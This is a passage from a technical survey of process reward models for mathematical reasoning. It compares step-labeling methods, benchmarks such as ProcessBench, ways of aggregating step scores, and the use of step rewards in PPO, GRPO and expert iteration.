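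*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling* also compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels in PRM800K. The two sets of labels agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps, well below the 86% that Wang and colleagues found on easier problems. A general-purpose completer with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

### LLM judges and human labels compared

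An LLM judge reads the solution and gives a verdict on each step, so it doesn't need to sample continuations. It could mark the step that subtracts groups from pens as wrong even though the bill is right. But its labels are limited by its own mathematical ability, and *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can vary with the wording of the prompt.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on four datasets. Two were the public Math-Shepherd data and PRM800K. The other two contained the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels from 8 completions per step and the other with labels from a 72-billion-parameter LLM judge.

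They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, is 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the exact first error and b is the share of error-free solutions it accepts. A PRM that accepts every solution therefore scores zero. The table gives F1 in percent on problems from four sources, ordered from easiest on the left to hardest on the right.

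| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

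The PRM trained on human labels had the best average score and used the fewest solutions. Its labels covered only MATH problems, but it also did best on the two harder sets. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels did best on grade-school problems and fell far behind on olympiad problems, where a completer is more likely to fail even when it starts from a correct step.

The two middle rows are the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. The human-labeled solutions came from other models and other problems, which may explain part of the gap between human labels and the rest. The ranking also depends on the test, since the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels came out slightly ahead when the PRMs chose among complete solutions.

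The accuracies behind the F1 scores show that both PRMs missed most errors on OlympiadBench, but only the one trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels often rejected sound solutions. It found the first error in 12.7% of flawed solutions and passed 41.3% of sound ones. The PRM trained on the judge's labels found the first error in 24.7% of flawed solutions and passed 97.1% of sound ones.

Zhang and colleagues also looked separately at trace errors, the wrong steps in solutions with correct answers. Averaged over the four sources, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data located 3.8% of these errors and the PRM trained on human labels located 38.2%, although one source supplied only seven cases. The pens example suggests that Monte Carlo labels will hide this kind of error.

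The judge in this comparison is now an old model, and it did not reason at length before answering. When prompted to find errors in ProcessBench directly, it scored 61.2, while o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. A better judge would probably produce better labels, so the gap between judge labels and human labels in the table may no longer hold.

### Consensus filtering

The same team then combined the two automatic methods through consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

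Filtering helps because the methods tend to make different mistakes. A completer may correct a false statement that a judge would flag, and a judge may miss an error that stops every continuation from succeeding. In a long solution, the two are unlikely to choose the same wrong step by chance. They can still share a mistake, however. If the judge checked only whether Ana's bill is 8 dollars, both would pass the faulty pens solution, and the filter would keep it as an example of sound reasoning.

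The filter reduces the amount of training data but not the labeling work, because it needs both the completions and the judge's verdicts before it can discard a solution. For the PRMs they released, the researchers built a larger set of 3 million solutions and filtered it to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an average F1 of 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the much larger judge that had helped label its data. The 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 78.3.

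Hard and soft labels performed about equally well on the unfiltered 3 million solutions, but hard labels were clearly better on the filtered set. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels often score correct steps below 1 because the completer may fail later, which blurs the distinction between correct and incorrect steps that the PRM should learn. They also varied how many of the 8 completions had to succeed for a step to count as correct, and requiring only one worked best.

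Luo and colleagues found the opposite. Their PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard ones. The studies used different solutions, models and tests, so their results don't show which labels are better in general.

### Better labels from the same completions

More recent work tries to save labeling effort or to get more from imperfect labels. Most of these studies report scores on ProcessBench, but the scores are hard to compare between studies. PRMs trained on plain Monte Carlo labels average from 19.9 to 40.1, because the studies use different base models and solutions. Comparisons within each study are more reliable.

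Ding and colleagues sample completions only where they are likely to help. When a model usually solves a problem, they accept its correct solutions without checking the steps, since few of these contain errors, and sample completions only for its wrong solutions. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can do the labeling, and they report using 6% of the usual inference compute in total.

They also adjust the labels for the completer's ability. Mistakes in locating the first error are most common in the two steps before its apparent position. For those steps, they divide the success rate by the rate at which the completer solves the whole problem, and cap the result at 1. If the completer solves a problem half the time, a step with 4 successes in 8 gets a label of 1, and a step with 2 successes in 8 gets 0.5. Their full method raised F1 from 19.9 to 59.1. It needs reference answers and problems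 that the completer can already solve fairly often.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling* keeps all the completions and corrects the labels in two stages. First, a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge looks for successful completions that explicitly corrected the step in question, and these count as failures for that step. Second, the researchers train a PRM on the revised labels, have it score the same steps, and replace any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a threshold with that score. They then retrain the PRM and repeat the process, using thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

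With 128,000 solutions, average F1 was 30.4 for the original labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training. The method improves the labels but doesn't reduce the work of producing them, since it still needs 8 completions per step, reference answers and a judge. Its first stage would miss the error in the pens solution, because the subtraction gives the right bill and a completion can reach the correct answer without correcting it. The second stage could change that label, but only if the PRM had learned from other problems that such a step is wrong. It could also replace correct labels with the PRM's mistakes.

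*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) instead reduces the amount of training data. It uses existing completion counts to score how useful each solution is for training, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Scoring needs no further model calls, but the completions must already have been generated.

### Labels without completions

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, replace completions with a direct measurement of the model's expectations. They ask how much a step raises the probability that a model assigns to the right answer, compared with how much it raises the probability of plausible wrong answers. For a problem q, step $s_i$, right answer A and M wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$, the reward is

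$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

Calculating the probability of each answer takes the model much less computation than writing out a continuation. Suppose a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers that of a single wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.02. Its reward is ln(0.8/0.4) + ln(0.10/0.02) ≈ 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. The researchers used four wrong answers and averaged the results over several wordings of the prompt.

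They labeled 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions this way and compared these labels with ones made from 8 completions per step on the same solutions. Labeling took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens, and the resulting PRM had an average F1 of 34.6, against 27.7 for the PRM trained on the completion-based labels. The labels were noisiest for opening steps, so a second version used completions for those steps. Its PRM scored 36.8, but it cut labeling time by only 70% and tokens by only 82%.

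The method depends heavily on the wrong answers. When Lee and colleagues used only the probability of the right answer, F1 in a separate comparison fell from about 39 to 16. The method therefore needs reference answers, believable wrong answers and a model whose token probabilities are available. It would also reward the bogus pens subtraction, since "she pays 8 dollars" makes 2 dollars a much more likely answer.

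Bao and colleagues start with only solutions marked right or wrong. They convert each step into a vector of numbers and train a small network to predict from all the vectors whether the solution succeeds. They then replace every vector with a blank one and gradually restore the real ones, recording how much each step contributes to the change in the prediction. The contributions add up to the total change, so the method divides the predicted outcome among the steps. As a check, they discard a step's label if blanking out that step suggests the opposite label.

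A second set of labels comes from comparing similar steps across solutions. A step scores well if the solutions containing its nearest matches succeed more often than average. This could help with the pens error, because subtracting groups from items gives the wrong answer for most other prices. The PRM's average F1 was 60.0, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o as a judge. The method needs no completions or judge, but it depends on outcome labels and on how well the small network predicts success.

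All the Monte Carlo methods, and both of these alternatives, use known answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* removes this requirement too. It inserts a plus or minus sign after each step and reads off the probability that a language model assigns to each sign. The score for a first error at step j is

$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+$$

For a solution without errors, the score is the sum of the plus terms for all steps. Suppose the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.70 after the three lines of the faulty pens solution. Before taking logarithms, an error in the second line scores 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, and no error scores 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.27. The method would choose the second line, although the final answer is right.

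The method described so far is an LLM judge that outputs probabilities instead of a written verdict. The researchers extend it by scoring several solutions together in one long prompt, so that each solution and its proposed labels serve as examples for the next. They then train a PRM to propose the error positions that get the highest joint score. In early versions, the PRM could get a high score by giving every solution the same label, whatever its errors, so the researchers added a correction.

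The researchers trained on the solutions in PRM800K without the human labels. F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench were 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8. The same model, judging each solution separately, scored 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for an ordinary PRM trained on human labels. Instead of human labels, the method depends on a scoring model that can already recognize many mathematical errors and can read several solutions at once. The researchers used one with 14 billion parameters, and suggest that a stronger model could supply the scores while a smaller one becomes the PRM.

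## Training and testing a process reward model

Training a PRM is fairly simple once the solutions have step labels. Developers start with a language model that can already do some mathematics and train it to output a score at the end of each step. Testing the PRM is harder because the usual test measures how well it picks correct answers, which it can do without detecting bad steps.

### From language model to step scorer

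A language model's last layer, called the head, produces the probabilities for the next token. One way to build a PRM is to keep this head and train the model to predict a label token after each step, such as a plus sign for correct or a minus sign for incorrect. The probability of the plus sign is the step's score. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues built the baseline PRM in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) this way. Zhang and colleagues instead replaced the head with two small layers that output a single number, and read that number at the last token of each step.

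Both designs can use the same loss, binary cross-entropy. If $q_t$ is the score for step t, $y_t$ is its label (1 or 0) and A is the set of labeled steps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\left[\,y_t \log q_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-q_t)\,\right]$$

Suppose a PRM gives the three lines of the faulty pens solution scores of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60, and their labels are 1, 0 and 0. The three loss terms are 0.02, 0.11 and 0.92, so training would mostly lower the score for the last line. Zhang and colleagues removed every step after the first error from their training data. Here, that would remove the last line and cut the average loss from 0.35 to 0.06. For soft labels, they instead used the squared difference between score and label as the loss.

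The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is low so that training doesn't overwrite what the model already knows. Khalifa and colleagues used 6 × 10⁻⁵ for their 14-billion-parameter baseline. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for a 4-billion-parameter model.

The trained PRM scores every step of a solution in a single pass. This works because its output at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so later steps cannot influence earlier scores.

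Cross-entropy treats each step as a separate question, and nothing in it ties one step's score to the next. Gan and colleagues add that link. Their model predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that step t introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes an earlier error. The probability that the reasoning is sound after step t is then

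$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If the pens subtraction has a break probability of 0.9, p falls from 0.98 to about 0.10. If the next line corrects the mistake and has a repair probability of 0.8, p rises back to about 0.8. The last value of p depends on every step, so solutions marked only right or wrong can also help train the model. Gan and colleagues combined a fifth of PRM800K with outcome-labeled solutions and reached an average F1 of 65.8 on ProcessBench, while the same design trained on the step labels alone reached 58.3.

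### PRMs that write a critique first

A PRM that scores in one pass cannot work through a step before scoring it. A generative PRM gives its verdict as text, and most write a critique first, in which they can redo a calculation or check an inference. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes one version that outputs only a verdict for each step and another that writes a rationale before each verdict.

Khalifa and colleagues built ThinkPRM from models that already reason at length. They had a 32-billion-parameter model critique solutions from PRM800K, then trained on 1,000 critiques whose step verdicts all matched the human labels. This used about 8,000 step labels, compared with 712,000 for their baseline PRM. Training the 14-billion-parameter version took 1.5 hours on one GPU. Both PRMs were trained only on mathematics, but ThinkPRM was better than the baseline at choosing solutions in other fields, by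 8 percentage points on 86 graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 on 200 programming problems.

The short training matters because without it, a reasoning model often fails as a judge. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, the 14-billion-parameter model gave no usable verdict for 13% to 19% of solutions. In some critiques the model repeated itself, and in others it tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution. After training, the share without a usable verdict was 2.3%.

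In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a PRM to include code in its critiques. It analyses the step in words, writes code to check it, runs the code and reads the output before giving a verdict. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, while a PRM trained on the same labels to give verdicts without critiques scored 60.0. Averaging the scores from eight critiques raised the result to 80.5. The written analysis contributed more than the code, since eight critiques scored 78.8 with analysis alone and 69.6 with code alone. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote the critiques used to train GenPRM, so part of the gain may come from that model's knowledge, which was not available to the verdict-only PRM.

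A critique can also help the policy revise its work. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two policies that averaged 45.7% on four sets of mathematics problems. After three rounds of revision, the average rose to 51.5% when the policies used GenPRM's critiques and to 46.1% when they used their own critiques.

*GPRM* (2026) adds each verdict to the text the PRM reads before judging the next step. This could make the verdicts more consistent, but it could also carry a mistake into later verdicts. Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar effect in ThinkPRM, which became more likely to reject later steps once it had rejected one. They also found that its scores tended to bunch near 0 and 1, which makes it harder to tell a doubtful step from a clearly wrong one.

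The main drawback of a PRM that writes critiques is the compute it uses at inference. ThinkPRM's training critiques averaged 1,037 tokens, and at test time most ran from 1,000 to 5,000. In a training loop with 16 attempts per problem, one 1,000-token critique of each attempt adds 16,000 generated tokens per problem, while a PRM that scores in one pass adds none.

A smaller PRM can require more computation than a larger one. GenPRM with 7 billion parameters and eight critiques beat Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM on ProcessBench, 80.5 to 78.3. But if a solution has 400 tokens and each critique has 1,000, the smaller model does about twice as much arithmetic, and it has to generate each critique one token at a time.

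### From step scores to a solution score

To rank whole solutions, a system has to combine each solution's step scores into one score. Suppose a solution's steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7. The minimum is 0.2, the product is about 0.10 and the last score is 0.7. The minimum and the product both indicate that the solution is probably wrong, while the last score mostly leaves out the bad step.

The minimum and the product can also rank solutions differently, because every extra step scored below 1 lowers the product. A solution with twenty steps at 0.95 has a product of 0.36 and a minimum of 0.95. A solution with three steps at 0.98, 0.60 and 0.98 has a product of 0.58 and a minimum of 0.60. The short solution ranks higher by product despite its doubtful step, while the long one ranks higher by minimum.

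How to score a whole solution from its step scores depends on what those scores estimate. If the training data stop at the first error, each score estimates the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are. Multiplying these gives the chance that the whole solution is correct, which justifies the product that Lightman and colleagues used. If every step after an error also counts as incorrect, the last score alone estimates that chance.

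Monte Carlo labels make each score a forecast of whether the final answer will be right. Multiplying several forecasts of the same event has no clear meaning, and the last forecast is based on the most information. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. For PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last score picked right answers more often than the product or the minimum, but for PRMs trained on human or judge labels it did worse. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* instead uses the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for those that output other real-valued scores.

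A system can also use weighted voting, which adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each final answer and returns the answer with the highest total. If three solutions to the pens problem answer 2 dollars and score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and a fourth answers 3 dollars and scores 0.9, best-of-N returns 3 dollars. Weighted voting returns 2 dollars, because the scores for that answer total 1.3, more than 0.9. Khalifa and colleagues used weighted voting in most of their tests, so their gains come from the votes as well as the PRM.

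### What best-of-N misses

Best-of-N is the easiest way to test a PRM, because it needs only problems with known answers. The natural baseline is majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and uses no reward model. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods using eight solutions per problem and averaged the results over seven test sets. A perfect selector, which picks a correct solution whenever one of the eight is correct, would have scored 74.7%.

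| Selector | Best-of-8 accuracy, % | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 66.2 | – |
| First 7B PRM, Monte Carlo hard labels | 65.5 | 40.2 |
| First 7B PRM, Monte Carlo soft labels | 64.4 | 40.2 |
| First 7B PRM, human labels | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Released 7B PRM | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Released 72B PRM | 69.3 | 78.3 |
| 72B ORM | 68.9 | 38.9 |

None of the first three PRMs beat majority voting on average. Their best-of-8 results were within about a point of each other, although the one trained on human labels was 16 points better at locating errors. The mismatch between the two measures is even clearer for the 72-billion-parameter ORM, which picked right answers almost as often as the PRM of the same size but scored half as high on ProcessBench.

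Trace errors explain part of this. A PRM gets no credit for giving the faulty pens solution a low score, and it may lose a point if the solution it ranks higher has a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues had people read solutions with correct answers, and the share with faulty reasoning rose with problem difficulty. The penalty for scoring bad steps low is therefore probably largest on hard problems.

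Some PRMs also score solutions largely by the final answer. Four PRMs released by other groups gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. When step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product, the lowest score has the most influence on the ranking, so these PRMs worked much like ORMs. The PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released gave the final step the lowest score much less often.

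Gan and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. When they trained their model on outcome labels alone, its average best-of-N accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 74.2%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 56.2. Good best-of-N results are therefore weak evidence that a PRM can find a bad step.

### Tests that ask for the first error

ProcessBench tests this ability directly. Its solutions came from 12 models and average about seven steps each, and human experts marked the errors.

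ProcessBench scores from different papers can't always be compared directly. A PRM that outputs numbers needs a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. For three of its PRMs, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which gives those PRMs a small unfair advantage. Khalifa and colleagues report F1 scores of up to 87.3, but they appear to grade only a yes-or-no verdict on each solution. Random guessing scores 39.1 on the same problems, so these figures aren't comparable with scores for finding the exact wrong step.

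Two later benchmarks are harder. Hard2Verify, the olympiad benchmark from Pandit and colleagues, uses solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, with about 14 steps each, and set aside 40 examples per field for choosing thresholds. The table gives F1 for finding the first error.

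| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' 7B PRM | 73.5 | 32.5 | 26.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues' 72B PRM | 78.3 | 37.3 | 37.4 |
| GenPRM 32B, eight critiques | 82.6 | – | – |
| o1-mini as judge | 87.9 | – | – |
| GPT-5 as judge | – | 69.7 | – |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 80.1 | – | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge | 84.4 | – | 64.4 |

The oldest judge, o1-mini, has the highest ProcessBench score in the table. This may be because the prompts differed, or because the newer models lose points where the labels are ambiguous. The scores on the other two benchmarks probably understate what judges can do now, because stronger models have come out since.

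The large PRM loses more than half its score on both later benchmarks. On Hard2Verify, the weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct, including steps backed only by a convincing but incomplete argument. Even for GPT-5, deciding whether a solution contained any error was much easier (F1 of 89.5) than finding the first one.

In flawed solutions on LSR-Ben, the four best PRMs missed the first error 53% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the four best judges. But the judges more often flagged a correct step before the first error (29% against 23%). Training on subjects beyond mathematics helped. VersaPRM, an 8-billion-parameter PRM trained this way, scored 34.1, close to the 72-billion-parameter mathematics PRM.

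### Agreement among models

A PRM may be unnecessary if the goal is only to pick the right answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested a panel of four models that each solve the problem once, independently. The panel's most common answer determines which of 12 solutions to return. One of the four models, Qwen3-235B, generated all 12, and every method chose from this same set.

| Selector, accuracy in % | MATH (500 problems) | Graduate science (198) | AIME 2024 (30) |
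|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the 12 solutions | 95.2 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues' 72B PRM | 94.6 | 32.3 | 50.0 |
| ThinkPRM 14B | 93.6 | 26.8 | 33.3 |
| AceMath 72B (an ORM) | 95.6 | 30.3 | 56.7 |
| Panel of four models | 96.6 | 35.9 | 56.7 |

The panel clearly beat both PRMs on MATH. Its leads over the ORM on MATH and over the 72-billion-parameter PRM on science could be due to chance, and 30 competition problems are too few to separate close results. The PRMs date from 2025 and judged a newer model's solutions, so a more recent PRM might do better.

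Agreement between separately trained models is evidence that an answer is right, because the models tend to make different mistakes and their wrong answers are less likely to match. Resampling one model repeats its most common mistakes. On the 30 competition problems, the majority of 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time, and the majority of four answers from four models was right 70% of the time.

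The method fails when the whole panel shares a mistake. Liu models the chance that M models all give the same wrong answer as

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a model gives the most tempting wrong answer when it errs. If four models have an average accuracy of 0.8 and an error correlation of 0.5, all four are wrong on 7% of problems, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. They all give the same wrong answer on 0.06% of problems if s is 0.3, and on 4.6% if s is 0.9. Liu measured rates of zero on competition problems, 3% on graduate science and 14% on a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge.

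The panel requires generating four full solutions per problem, while a PRM that scores in one pass only reads the candidates. The panel also compares only final answers, so it would accept the faulty pens solution and cannot replace a PRM as a source of step rewards.

### Checks before using a PRM as a reward

A team that wants to train a policy on a PRM's scores should first have people label some of that policy's own solutions, in the subjects it will train on. The drop in scores from ProcessBench to LSR-Ben shows that a good score on one kind of problem doesn't guarantee a good score on another. The team should record missed errors and false alarms separately, because the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the length of the solution. If a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will reject at least one step in 64% of correct 50-step solutions.

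A PRM's ability to find errors needs to be scored separately on solutions that contain them. Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM found the faulty step in 58% of such solutions in ProcessBench, averaged over the benchmark's four sources. None of the other groups' PRMs they tested reached 50%. Training with even the best of these PRMs would reward many bad steps.

Best-of-N is still useful for comparing the PRM with majority voting, an ORM and a panel of models. The team can also remove the final step from every solution before scoring. If the PRM then ranks solutions much worse, it was probably scoring the final answers rather than the reasoning. Another variation is to increase N, which makes the samples more likely to include a bad solution that the PRM overrates. If accuracy falls as N grows, that is a warning, because training will push the policy towards the same solutions.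 In Khalifa and colleagues' physics test, accuracy with their one-pass PRM dropped substantially at 32 solutions.

The last check is a short training run, which the team should judge with an answer checker and human readers of the reasoning, not by the PRM's own scores. Gan and colleagues' results show why tests that take less compute aren't enough. An ordinary PRM trained on human step labels raised average accuracy from 64.4% for a single solution to 69.1% in best-of-N. They then used this kind of PRM in reinforcement learning, only on problems where every attempt had failed. The policy's accuracy went from 59.2% to 59.0%, while GRPO with an answer checker alone reached 63.0%.

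## Using step rewards in reinforcement learning

Under outcome supervision, a policy learns nothing from a problem it always fails. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong, GRPO gives every token an advantage of zero. A PRM may still score some steps in those attempts higher than others, and this potential training signal is one of the strongest reasons to use step rewards.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, a group with k successes in G attempts produces an update proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. With eight attempts, this factor is 0.5 if four succeed, 0.33 if one succeeds, and 0 if all or none succeed.

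Groups without a signal are common. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 16 attempts per problem. Every attempt was wrong in about 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of groups were either all right or all wrong when a 9-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school problems with four attempts each. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run where the task was far beyond the model's ability and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 rounds of training.

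Suppose eight attempts at the pens problem all fail. Six miscount the groups in the first line. The other two correctly calculate the bill of 8 dollars but get the last subtraction wrong. The table assumes a perfect PRM and uses the summing rule from *DeepSeekMath*.

| Attempts | Outcome advantage | Step scores | Advantage in steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that miscount the groups | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −1.34, −0.89, −0.45 |
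| Two that slip in the last line | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | +4.02, +1.79, −0.45 |

With step scores, the policy learns to count the groups correctly before it has ever reached the right answer. But a less accurate PRM could do harm. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that graded rewards can give a failed attempt a positive advantage because it is less bad than the rest of its group. If the PRM had overrated two wrong lines, the policy would have learned them, with no successful attempt in the group to counteract them. Gan and colleagues used an ordinary PRM on all-wrong groups like this one and saw no gain. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025), which also makes rewards differ within such groups, reports a better average result but not an improvement on every benchmark.

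Other remedies use only outcomes. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This avoids updates with no training signal, but the model still has to generate the solutions that are discarded. Feng and colleagues keep the all-wrong groups and penalize a wrong answer more heavily if the policy was more confident in it.

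### Selecting each step from 96 candidates

Uesato and colleagues used a PRM in expert iteration, a training method that doesn't calculate advantages. It uses the PRM to build better solutions than the policy usually writes, then trains the policy to imitate them.

1. Sample a set C of 96 candidates for the next step.
2. Keep the candidate with the highest PRM score:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a \in C} \text{PRM}(x, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}, a)$$

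3. Continue from that step until the solution gives a final answer or reaches 15 steps.
4. Train the policy on the finished solutions by ordinary next-token prediction, then repeat. The researchers ran five rounds and kept the best policy.

In the ORM version, the policy writes 96 whole solutions and the ORM picks one. The PRM version generates about the same amount of text but has to pause for scoring after every step.

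Each step counts as a separate episode, so it gets no credit for what happens later. The researchers' safety argument for process supervision depends on this. However, a correct but useless line, such as "12 is also 2 × 6", can score higher than one that moves the solution forward. When the researchers selected step by step at test time, the final-answer error rate was 1 to 2 percentage points higher than when they chose among whole solutions.

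### PPO with a reward at the end of each step

PPO can already handle a reward at any token, so the main change is to put the PRM's score for each step on that step's last token. The algorithm then adds up the rewards from each token onwards. Lambert writes this sum, called the return, as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the advantage is $G_t - V(s_t)$, where $V(s_t)$ is the value network's estimate of the return from that point.

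Suppose the PRM scores the three lines of the faulty solution to the pens problem 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60. With γ = 1, the returns at the start of each line are 1.68, 0.70 and 0.60. If the value network predicted 2.0, 1.6 and 0.8, the advantages are −0.32, −0.90 and −0.20, so the bogus subtraction in the second line gets the largest penalty. With an outcome reward and the same γ, the return would be 1 at every token.

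The discount factor γ controls how far back credit reaches. At γ = 0.99 per token, a token gets credit for 37% of a reward that arrives 100 tokens later. At γ = 0, only the last token of each step would get any credit, although the mistake may be in the middle of the step.

Wang and colleagues tested this design with a PRM trained on their Monte Carlo labels. The training raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with an ORM reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Step rewards did better than a learned outcome reward in this test, but the comparison doesn't include PPO with an answer checker.

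Adding up positive step scores also rewards the model for taking extra steps. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer attempts.

### GRPO with step scores

The table of failed attempts used the summing rule from *DeepSeekMath*, which works as follows. If R is the set of all step scores in the group and $r_{i,j}$ is the score of step j in solution i, the normalised score and the advantage of a token t are

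$$\tilde r_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}, \qquad \hat A_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\, \tau_j \ge t} \tilde r_{i,j}$$

where $\tau_j$ is the position of the last token in step j. In the example with eight failed attempts, the scores have a mean of 1/6 and a standard deviation of 0.37. A correct step therefore becomes +2.24 and a wrong one −0.45, and the opening line of the better attempts gets 2.24 + 2.24 − 0.45, or about 4.02.

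The main training run sampled 64 solutions per problem. In a separate comparison using a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better on both benchmarks with step scores than with one score per solution.

Normalising PRM scores creates a problem that doesn't arise with an answer checker. A PRM rarely gives identical scores, even when every solution is right. If it scores all the correct steps between 0.96 and 0.98, dividing by their small standard deviation turns these differences into full-sized advantages, and the policy then learns from what may be only noise in the PRM.

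### Mixing step and outcome rewards

A mixed reward uses the answer checker to keep training focused on right answers and the PRM to distinguish between solutions with the same outcome. The simplest version gives each solution a single reward, $r_i = o_i + \lambda \bar s_i$, where $o_i$ is the outcome reward, $\bar s_i$ is the average step score and λ is the mixing weight. If step scores lie between 0 and 1, any weight below 1 ensures that a wrong answer never gets a higher reward than a right one.

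But a low weight may not be enough to discourage faulty reasoning. In the original group of four attempts at the pens problem, the solution with the bogus subtraction has an average step score of 1/3 and keeps a positive advantage until λ exceeds 3. Above that weight, it receives less reward than the attempt with correct reasoning until the last line and a wrong answer.

Combining the advantages separately for each step avoids this trade-off. The subtraction has an outcome advantage of +1 and a step advantage of −2, so its combined advantage is 1 − 2λ, which is negative when λ exceeds 0.5. The penalty then falls mainly on the faulty line instead of equally on the whole solution.

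If a GRPO loop adds the outcome and PRM rewards before normalising them, the PRM's weight λ has no effect in a group where every attempt fails. The outcome rewards are all zero, so λ multiplies both the differences between the solutions' rewards and their standard deviation, and cancels out. A weight of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. To keep the PRM's influence small in these groups, the loop has to normalise the two rewards separately before applying the weight.

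### Rewarding progress under a separate prover

A PRM that rewards correct steps may also discourage useful exploration. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to a right answer. They therefore reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success.

Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 before the first step, then 0.6, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 after the next four steps. The progress rewards are

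$$0.6-0.5=+0.1, \quad 0.9-0.6=+0.3, \quad 0.1-0.9=-0.8, \quad 0.1-0.1=0$$

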